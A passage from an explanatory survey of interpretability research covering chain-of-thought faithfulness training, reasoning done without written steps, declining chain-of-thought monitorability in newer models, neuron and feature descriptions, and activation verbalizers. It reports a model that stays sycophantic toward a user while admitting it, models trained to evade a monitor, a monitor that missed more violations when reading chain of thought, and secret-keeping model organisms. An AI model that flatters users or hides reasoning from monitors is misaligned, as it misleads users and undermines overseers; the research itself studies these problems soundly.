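Tests of faithfulness give different results when everything in an explanation is true but one cause is missing. A hint test checks whether the explanation mentions a known cause, so it detects the omission but gives no credit for the accurate part. The NeuroFaith score counts only the concepts that an explanation names, so the accurate part raises the score and the omission has no effect. Prediction tests and sufficiency tests detect the missing cause only if it varies among the inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used similar questions from the same datasets in the same format, so its results provide little evidence about suggestions,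 formatting or anything else that stayed constant.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25% and the best model's 36.5% in the prediction test therefore measure different things, and a model could improve on one without improving on the other.

### Training explanations to be predictive

If a prediction test can score an explanation, it can also provide a training signal. Like Self-CTRL, which rewarded descriptions that fit a model's responses, the method of Hase and Potts compares the text with behavior. They call it counterfactual simulation training. For planted cues, it works as follows:

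1. Run the model on a question with a cue and on the same question without it.
2. Show another model, the simulator, the question with the cue, the chain of thought and the answer. Have it predict the answer without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its chain of thought to state the cue's influence, and repeat this up to ten times until the simulator gets it right.
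4. Train the model to produce the chains of thought that led to right predictions and avoid those that led to wrong ones.

With a small constant left out, the loss in the last step is

$$-R\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; \lambda R\log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r^+$ is a chain of thought that led to a right prediction, $r^-$ is one that led to a wrong prediction, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the answers that follow them. The weight $R$ depends on whether seeing the chain of thought changed the simulator's success compared with seeing the answer alone, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The loss penalizes a text when the simulator cannot tell from it whether the cue mattered, so claiming to have followed a cue that had no effect also counts as an error. The loss doesn't penalize the model for following a cue.

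One question came from a woman who had eaten the last donut after her husband said he was saving it for the morning. The user asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added, "I think the answer is no". Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion, argued that eating the donut was a minor matter, and answered no. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would adjust its response to the user's view. It still answered no. The training made the model's sycophancy visible to a reader but did not reduce it.

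On questions derived from SNLI, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87% after training, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the change came from the text rather than from the model's behavior. The training also worked on kinds of cue that the model had not seen. Prompting for faithful reasoning worked much less well, and letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer hardly helped.

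For more general changes to a question, the gain was only about 2 percentage points, and on two of the four datasets it came from more predictable answers rather than better explanations. Training on cues did not help with general changes, or vice versa. Training also helped less with cues that argued against an option, such as a comment that marked it as incorrect. The score that combines detections and false alarms rose from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer. Hase and Potts suggest that language models handle negation poorly. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to report one familiar kind of influence rather than influences in general.

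Bakker and Anwar's *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards chains of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. It needs neither cues nor a simulator. The researchers tried it on three models whose chains of thought had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had shortened them or taught the model to evade a monitor, and all three improved. Like Self-CTRL and counterfactual simulation training, this method does not check the text against the model's computation.

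### Reasoning that models do not write down

A chain of thought is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps, because those steps must then contain much of the reasoning. As models improve, they can do more of the reasoning internally before they write anything.

In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) measured how well models answer questions without writing any reasoning. They gave models more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and strategy, then estimated how long a person would need to answer the questions that a model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. The figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019, and if the trend continues, it will reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. These numbers are rough, partly because Claude Opus 4.7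 estimated the human times for some benchmarks. The uncertainty range for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff stress in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that they measured what models could do without writing out their reasoning, not what models hide. Some models write out reasoning they don't need. A three-minute time horizon might still be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test.

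Reports on newer models describe similar results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a design called recurrent depth, which lets the model work through a problem repeatedly before answering. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reports that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, or how well an observer can identify properties of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. According to a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehavior than those of earlier models.

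OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the change to several stages of development. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and some design changes increase this ability further. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, can give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives more evidence for the link with text prediction and argues that all leading developers should publish their figures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found, in *How AI systems are becoming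 harder to monitor* (2026), that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening.

Mayne and colleagues cite evidence that explanations are more faithful when a model's answer depends on them, and they expect fewer answers to depend on them in the future. If they are right, replacing a chain of thought with dots will change the answer less often, even when the text is accurate. Prediction tests will still work, because they do not require the model to have used the explanation.

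Researchers also have to test case by case whether a chain of thought helps an overseer. In a security simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions for violations. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not explain why the monitor did worse with the chain of thought or give the number of records. AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. In other studies, reading the chain of thought helped monitors find problems they had otherwise missed.

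## Describing what a single neuron does

Researchers can also ignore a model's answers and describe its parts one at a time. The smallest part is a neuron, a unit whose activity is one number in an activation. In the toy network, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are neurons. A language model has too many neurons for people to study by hand, so in 2023 researchers at OpenAI had one language model describe the neurons of another.

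### Writing a description and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Their method had three steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 excerpts of text and find the 20 that activate the neuron most. Show them to GPT-4, along with the neuron's activity at each token, and have it write a short description.
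2. Give GPT-4 the description and some excerpts without the neuron's activity. Have it predict the activity at each token.
3. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

If $a_i$ is the actual activity at token $i$, $s_i$ is the predicted activity, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

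A perfect match scores 1, and a description that is no help scores about 0. One of the neurons the researchers found responded to "don't stop". Suppose GPT-4 describes such a neuron as responding to the word "stop", and the excerpt is "Please don't stop the music", with each word as one token:

| | Please | don't | stop | the | music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
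| Predicted activity | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows average 2, so the score is $60/\sqrt{48 \times 80}$, or about 0.97.

OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the description captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when OpenAI tried the method on larger models. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

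### What a high score can hide

The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because the neuron doesn't activate on "stop" in most contexts. The score reflects this only if the excerpts include one of those contexts. If the second excerpt is "The bus stop was empty", GPT-4 predicts 10 for "stop" when the actual activity is 0, and the score over all ten tokens drops to 0.62. If the second excerpt doesn't contain "stop", GPT-4 correctly predicts zeros and the score stays at 0.97.

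The second case is much more common. As Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain, OpenAI computed each score from ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. They imagined a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the description "year 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all excerpts does, the chance of this is

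$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, that is about 0.5%. A description that is wrong about half of what it covers would therefore nearly always get a perfect score.

A neuron can also have several roles. Some neurons in image models respond to things as different as poetry and dice. If the strongest examples all involve poetry, GPT-4 will get no examples of dice. If they include poetry and dice, a short phrase may not cover both.

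Even an accurate description of when a neuron is active may not reveal what it does. OpenAI's example was a neuron that activates on periods. It might be causing later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might be counting sentences. The description "periods" would score equally well in both cases. OpenAI also warned that high-scoring descriptions might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they only state a correlation.

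Bills and colleagues had a second score that came closer to measuring effects. They replaced the neuron's activity with GPT-4's predictions and measured how much this changed GPT-2's output, compared with replacing the activity with its average. If the average changes the output by 0.10 and the predictions change it by 0.02, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 0.8. This score took a lot of computation and roughly agreed with the correlation, so they mostly used the correlation. The second score also tests only whether the predictions are close enough for the rest of the network to behave normally, so it would not distinguish the capital-letter neuron from the sentence counter.

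### Testing the descriptions that scored best

Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, another language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description, and the researchers put these into sentences. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those fit the description.

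Only 64% of the words that fit a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the words that activated it fit the description. For example, a neuron described as responding to "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 in one sentence but not on 2003 in another. Within this group, descriptions with higher OpenAI scores were not more accurate. The correlation between the OpenAI score and a measure that combined the two percentages was −0.1.

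Some descriptions were too vague to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might include all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Huang and colleagues suggested that explanations might be better written in a programming language. Code would remove the ambiguity, but most people who want an explanation in words could not read it.

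They then tested the descriptions by changing neurons' activity. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron carries the year, replacing its activity with its value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometers or naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked neurons by how well a matching description scored, replaced the activity of a growing share of them, and compared the effect with that of doing the same to randomly chosen neurons.

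The descriptions were mostly no better than chance at finding neurons that mattered. They did better for numbers, but still much worse than a simple method that picked neurons with high activity on the relevant words and low activity on others. That method had an advantage because it used the words from the test, but a useful description should at least beat a random choice.

Some of the descriptions may be correct despite this result. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer, and even in the first layer the effect came from hundreds of neurons together. A neuron may respond to years, as its description states, but contribute too little to change the answer by itself. In that case, part of the problem is the choice to describe single neurons.

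### Changing the unit

Bills and colleagues had already tried describing combinations of neurons. They started from a random combination, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the combination to fit the description better, and repeated the process. In one layer, the average score rose to 0.72, compared with 0.15 for single neurons. Some of that gain came from choosing the combinations to raise the score.

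The usual reason for preferring combinations of neurons to single neurons was the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more things than it has neurons, so it must represent each thing by a combination of neurons, and one neuron takes part in many unrelated combinations. If this is right, no description of a single neuron can be both short and accurate.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these combinations. Like the transcoder that researchers used to trace Haiku's addition, it has many features that are mostly inactive, but it rebuilds the activation it receives instead of imitating one of the model's components. If $h$ is the activation, $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the combination of neurons that the feature stands for, the autoencoder learns to make

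$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and nearly all the $z_i$ are zero. One sparse autoencoder for a layer of Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, has about 131,000 features, of which 51 are active on average.

These features have no labels either, and there can be millions of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a cheaper way to describe them. A program gives Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 short passages that activate a feature, and the model writes a description. This costs about $200 per million features.

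They found that the choice of passages affects the description. A model that sees only the strongest examples tends to write a precise description that misses most other cases. If it sees examples across the full range of activity, its description can become too broad to mean much. EleutherAI illustrates both errors with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every real case but also many false ones, while "'stop' after 'don't'" covers no false cases but misses "won't stop".

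### New ways to score a description

A feature of a sparse autoencoder is inactive almost all the time, so Paulo and colleagues thought a description should mainly help a reader tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. They proposed five scores, four of which test this directly:

| Score | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a language model with the description can pick out the passages that activate the feature |
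| Fuzzing | Whether it can tell if the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature |
| Surprisal | Whether the description makes activating passages easier for a language model to predict |
| Embedding | Whether a program that compares meanings rates the description as closer to activating passages than to others |
| Intervention | Whether changing the feature makes the model write text that fits the description |

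Detection and fuzzing can catch different errors. A description that names the right word but not the right context can score well on fuzzing, where the scorer needs only the word, but worse on detection. In EleutherAI's early tests, though, the scorer failed to recognize wrongly marked passages, so its fuzzing scores gave little evidence that a description was precise.

The intervention score is for features whose role is easier to see in the output. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model write words to do with reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple pattern. With $z$ for the description, the score is

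$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the change})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a language model generates the description given the text. For the reputation feature, a description like "words about reputation" should become more likely after text full of such words. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the problem that descriptions based on inputs can miss a feature's role in the output.

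Paulo and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoder features were much easier to interpret than neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons. But many feature descriptions are still poor. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, checked EleutherAI's method by hand on 50 features of a smaller Gemma model and judged that 19 descriptions failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the next word, two were false, and three were unclear. One false description was "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

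Better descriptions did not get higher scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne had experts study 27 features, with tools for testing prompts and changing the features' activity. The experts' descriptions scored 58% on detection, compared with 85% for EleutherAI's method. For one feature, an expert wrote that it responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". That description scored 59%, while "the phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. More than 98% of a feature's activity is weaker and messier than the clean examples where it is most active, and the scorer, a small language model, had difficulty applying descriptions meant to cover that activity. An AI agent that could run experiments did no better than the standard method, and tended to reword its descriptions for a higher score instead of investigating further.

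### Goodfire's return to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the startup Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity, and in current models both can be strong.

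Cammarata thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for much of the evidence. The most famous neuron with seemingly unrelated roles, in an older image model, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now describes it as a detector of V shapes, which appear in both. He also argues that neurons acquire related roles during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think the neuron had two unrelated roles.

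The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, as the newsletter writer thezvi pointed out. They come from different models, and the old figure measured how well a description predicted a neuron's activity, while the new one is a judgment about whether the neuron has one main function. The closest to a fair comparison is Cammarata's second look at GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Because the model is the same as in 2023, better tools and a different standard must account for the whole difference. Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

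The technical evidence came in November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Descriptions of neurons usually fail to cover the weak activations, but this is less of a problem than it seemed if the model can mostly do without them.

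They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by function. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons used it, and they grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. *NeuronScope* (2026) also splits neurons into modes, but it uses AI agents to break up a broad description and group the parts by meaning.

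One of Goodfire's examples is a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado but, in rare cases, to tornadoes. Since both words end in "ado", this might be an offshoot of the kind Cammarata describes, though the link is weak. Suppose that 1% of the neuron's strong activations come from tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would be right 99% of the time and get an excellent score, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it to understand how the model processes a storm warning.

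To write the descriptions, Tigges and colleagues used AI agents that ran experiments on each neuron. They tested the results in four ways:

- **Detection:** A language model that had read the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- **Mode classification:** This tests whether the descriptions distinguish between the roles of a neuron that has more than one.
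- **Simulation:** A language model predicted the neuron's strong activity token by token. Putting the predictions in place of the removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- **Input synthesis:** A language model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is similar to the score that OpenAI found too expensive to use widely. It is stronger evidence than a correlation because it measures the effect on the model's output. The input synthesis result is also impressive, since many of EleutherAI's descriptions in 2024 had failed to produce sentences that activated the feature. But a text that strongly activates a neuron confirms only one of its roles. For example, a passage full of references to Colorado would pass this test without revealing anything about tornadoes.

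Detection is the weakest of these tests, because random text is easy to rule out. Almost any description that mentions Colorado would separate a passage about Denver from a random one. Separating the Denver passage from one about Utah would show whether the neuron responds to Colorado in particular or to the western United States. Huang and colleagues found this weakness in OpenAI's score, where random excerpts seldom contained a counterexample.

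Other interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic than the wider AI community. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning was too loose, and that several of the example neurons still seemed to have unrelated roles. The definition does leave room for judgment, because people can find something in common between many pairs of things. A proposed link is more convincing if it predicts new cases. The V-shape description does this, since the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames but not to rounded shapes.

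### Why a list of descriptions does not explain an output

Suppose every neuron in the toy network had an accurate description: $u$ could be "$a$ is more than twice $b$", $v$ could be "$a$ is less than twice $b$", and $w$ could be "the overall size of the numbers". For $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the active neurons are $u$ and $w$, and the answer is yes. For $a = 3$ and $b = 1.2$, the same neurons are active, so their descriptions are the same too, but the answer is no. Their values are now 0.3 and 1.08, which makes the output $2 \times 0.3 - 0.7 \times 1.08$, or about −0.16. An explanation of the different answers must therefore also include how active each neuron is and how much it pushes the output up or down.

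In a language model, a neuron can also match its description perfectly and still have little effect on the answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It identified 15 sparse autoencoder features that each responded strongly when a particular name was the answer. Removing one feature made its name somewhat less likely, but with all 15 removed at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of cases. The features that responded most selectively to a name also tended to have less effect on the output, so an explanation that cited the most selective features would often have cited the wrong ones.

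According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. He gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when active together with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. A description of either neuron alone would not mention the plan. Tigges and colleagues partly address this by tracing how neurons drive one another, but that requires studying the connections as well as the neurons.

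The list would also be too long to read. If removing 92.2% of activations affected GPT-2 XL no more than it affected Qwen, about 24,000 neurons would still be active enough to matter at a single token. An attribution graph shortens the list by keeping only the parts that contribute most to one output. Other methods have a language model describe the whole activation in free text.

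## Asking a second model what an activation contains

To describe a whole activation instead of one neuron, researchers can insert it into a second language model and ask that model a question about it. The second model, called a verbalizer, is usually a copy of the target model that produced the activation. The question can be about anything, such as the topic of the text or whether the target model is keeping a secret. But a verbalizer is a capable language model, so it can often produce a sensible answer without relying much on the activation.

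### From Patchscopes to Activation Oracles

A language model turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. An activation from a later layer is a list of the same length, so it can take a token's place. Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, rely on this substitution and need no training. A researcher might run the target model on "United States", copy the activation at the last token, and insert it in place of X in "What is the currency of X?" The model then answers as if the activation were a word in the question.

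Models that describe activations, called verbalizers, do it poorly without training. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) asked verbalizers questions about short texts that Llama 3.1 8B had read, giving them only its activation at the last token. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained methods Patchscopes and SelfIE scored 0.03 and 0.12, while trained verbalizers scored between 0.42 and 0.49.

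Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced training for this task in *LatentQA* (2024). They used conversations in which the assistant had an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. A language model given the instruction wrote answers to questions about the assistant's behavior. In one example, the assistant is about to discuss quantum mechanics, the question is how it engages the user, and the correct answer mentions logical paradoxes. The verbalizer gets the question and the conversation's activations, but not its text.

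If $x$ is the source text, $h(x)$ the activations, $q$ the question and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ the words of the correct answer, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log p\big(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1},\, h(x),\, q\big)$$

The verbalizer receives part of the target model's computation, unlike a text generator trained with the e-SNLI loss. But the correct answer still comes from the source text, because nobody knows what else the activations contain. The loss rewards a correct answer equally whether the verbalizer read what the target model inferred, rebuilt the source text and answered from that, or guessed from the question.

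In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on more varied data, hoping they would answer almost any question. The researchers combined the LatentQA questions with yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive. They also trained the verbalizer to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the inserted activations, a task that needs no labels and so can use any text. The full set had about a million examples, and training Qwen3 8B on it took only 10 GPU-hours.

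An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at the placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The formula scales $v$ to the same length as $h$. If $h$ is (8, 6), with length 10, and $v$ is (3, 4), with length 5, then $v$ doubles to (6, 8), and adding it to $h$ gives (14, 14). Activations from different layers can differ a lot in length, and the scaling gives them all the length of $h$.

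The most convincing test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, which had no secret word. The oracle gave the correct word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The question "What is the secret word?" contains no clue to the word, so at least some of these answers must have come from the activations.

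### A baseline that sees only the text

Most earlier tests of verbalizers did not rule out guessing in this way. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first posted in September 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues checked whether verbalizers needed the activations at all. They used a standard test with six kinds of fact, including a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the company that makes a product. The verbalizer received a question about the country, athlete or product, along with activations from a text that mentioned it. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the same question and the text itself. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

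| Model | Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The text-only model did at least as well on average, so a high score on this test is not evidence that a verbalizer reveals anything about the target model beyond that model's input. The result is still consistent with verbalizers using activations. A verbalizer needs the activation to detect that the text mentioned the United States, but it can then supply "dollar" from facts it learned in training.

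The researchers showed that a model can answer questions about activations by using source text reconstructed from them. They trained another model to reconstruct the text, a process called text inversion, and gave the result to an ordinary copy of Llama. With all the activations from layer 15, this two-step method averaged 64% on the six kinds of fact, compared with 61% for the LatentQA verbalizer on the same layer. The reconstructions were much less accurate with only one activation.

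### Questions about invented people

A better test needs facts that the target model has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues created PersonaQA for this purpose. It is a set of biographies and interviews about fictional people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The researchers trained a target model on these texts, ran it on a prompt that gave only a person's name, and asked a verbalizer about the person.

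The dataset has three versions. In the original, the facts fit the names, so a model with no information about Maria Silva can still guess that she comes from Brazil or Portugal. The shuffled version assigns the same facts to names at random, and the fantasy version uses made-up names and facts. The table gives accuracy for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Verbalizer trained on LatentQA |
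|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time on the original version, but only 3% of the time on the shuffled version, where the name was no longer a clue. Someone who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the verbalizer was reading the target model's knowledge. Patchscopes kept a higher average mainly because of sports and board games. Those categories have few common answers, and the scoring gave Patchscopes one attempt for each layer.

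When the verbalizer read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Its answers were based on what the name suggested rather than on what the target model had learned.

The researchers also tested the reverse case, in which the verbalizer had learned facts that the target had not. They trained the verbalizer on a new, larger fantasy set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute. When the target had also learned these facts, the LatentQA-style verbalizer averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%. When the target was an ordinary Llama model that had learned none of them, the averages were 27% and 37%. Random guessing among ten answers would be right 10% of the time, so these scores overstate what the verbalizers had learned. But the scores were no lower when the target had not learned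 the facts, which suggests that little of the content came from the target.

The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target model could answer questions about the invented people, but the facts may not have been in its activations when it had read only a name. Karvonen and colleagues found signs of this with their own shuffled version, where the target models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

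Activation Oracles did somewhat better on this data. Accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set, and accuracy for Claude Haiku 3.5 was 35%. Since the shuffling removed most of the clues in the names, these verbalizers probably extracted some facts from the activations. Most of their answers were still wrong, and a reader could not tell which ones to trust.

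### How a question invites a guess

The PersonaQA verbalizers filled gaps with what a name suggested, and verbalizers can also fill them with what the question suggests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained question-answering verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. For example, they could ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or whether the assistant had answered that way out of ethical concern.

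In one case, the conversation was about bypassing electronic locks, but the verbalizer produced unrelated text about brand names, saying that users choose "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable. The researchers note that their training used a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

A simple calculation shows how wording can decide an answer. Suppose that a question about ethical concern makes "yes" four times as likely as "no" before the verbalizer takes the activation into account, and that the activation favors "no" by two to one. The combined odds are

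$$\frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{1}$$

in favor of "yes". A neutral wording would start from even odds, and the same activation would then lead to "no". A weak or unclear activation leaves even more of the answer to the wording. A question that begins with "why" also assumes that there is a reason, and Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to say when they are unsure.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) gives a crude example of the same problem. Some wrong answers in its tests just repeated a word from the question, such as "secret".

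A verbalizer can also draw a conclusion that the target model never drew. Anthropic's blog post on the method, *Activation Oracles*, describes a hypothetical target model that has picked up several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle asked for the user's nationality might combine the clues and answer "Irish", which could be true of the user but wrong as a description of what the target model had concluded.

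An activation can also affect an oracle's calculation without changing its written answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the activation. When asked whether a chain of thought was sycophantic, they were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But the activation did affect the probability of "Yes", which was higher for a randomly chosen sycophantic case than for a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

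Researchers can cancel some of these effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", asking again with the options swapped, and averaging the results. This removes the oracle's preference for whichever option comes last, but both versions of the question still suggest that the model has a belief about which setting it is in.

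### Better questions and repeated answers

Bauer and colleagues think that the LatentQA questions may teach verbalizers to guess. If an activation doesn't contain the answer to a training question, the verbalizer can only lower its loss by producing a likely answer. They therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new questions from the target model's own chains of thought. It split each chain in two and wrote a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part, but plausibly answerable from its activations.

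Replacing the LatentQA questions raised the oracles' score on the researchers' benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. Three further changes, including feeding in activations from five layers instead of one, raised it to 0.44. Answers also became less vague, although the researchers write that the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

Asking the same question several times also helps. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 47% of the time. Keeping an answer only when at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94%, but only 19% of cases met that threshold. Agreement is less useful for catching a guess that the verbalizer makes every time, such as a country guessed from a name.

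In one test, an oracle had to explain why Qwen3 8B was about to change course in its reasoning. The oracle scored 2.1 out of 5 with the activations from the last 50 tokens, and 1.3 with only the last activation. The 2.1 was higher than Qwen3 8B's own score when it was given the full text.

### Writing out the text before answering

In AVPO, a method from Zhao and colleagues, a model called the inverter receives one activation and tries to write out the source text without seeing any question. A separate frozen model then answers questions from the inverter's reconstruction, without access to the activation or the source text. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the reconstruction already contained the mistake.

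The inverter first learns to reproduce source texts word for word. But this training treats all words alike, so an error in a date costs no more than an error in an article. In the next stage, the inverter writes eight versions of each text, and each version $\hat x$ of a text $x$ gets a reward:

$$R(x,\hat x) = \lambda_g G(x,\hat x) + \lambda_d D(x,\hat x) + \lambda_a A(x,\hat x)$$

$G$ is high if the frozen model can answer a question about the gist from $\hat x$, and $D$ is high if it can answer one about a detail. $A$ measures how well the names and numbers in $\hat x$ match those in $x$. The three weights add up to 1. One text described an awards ceremony hosted by Carl Reiner on March 9, 2002. "An award ceremony was held" would score low on $D$, and a version with the wrong host would score lower on $A$. The inverter then trains on pairs of versions to make the better one more likely.

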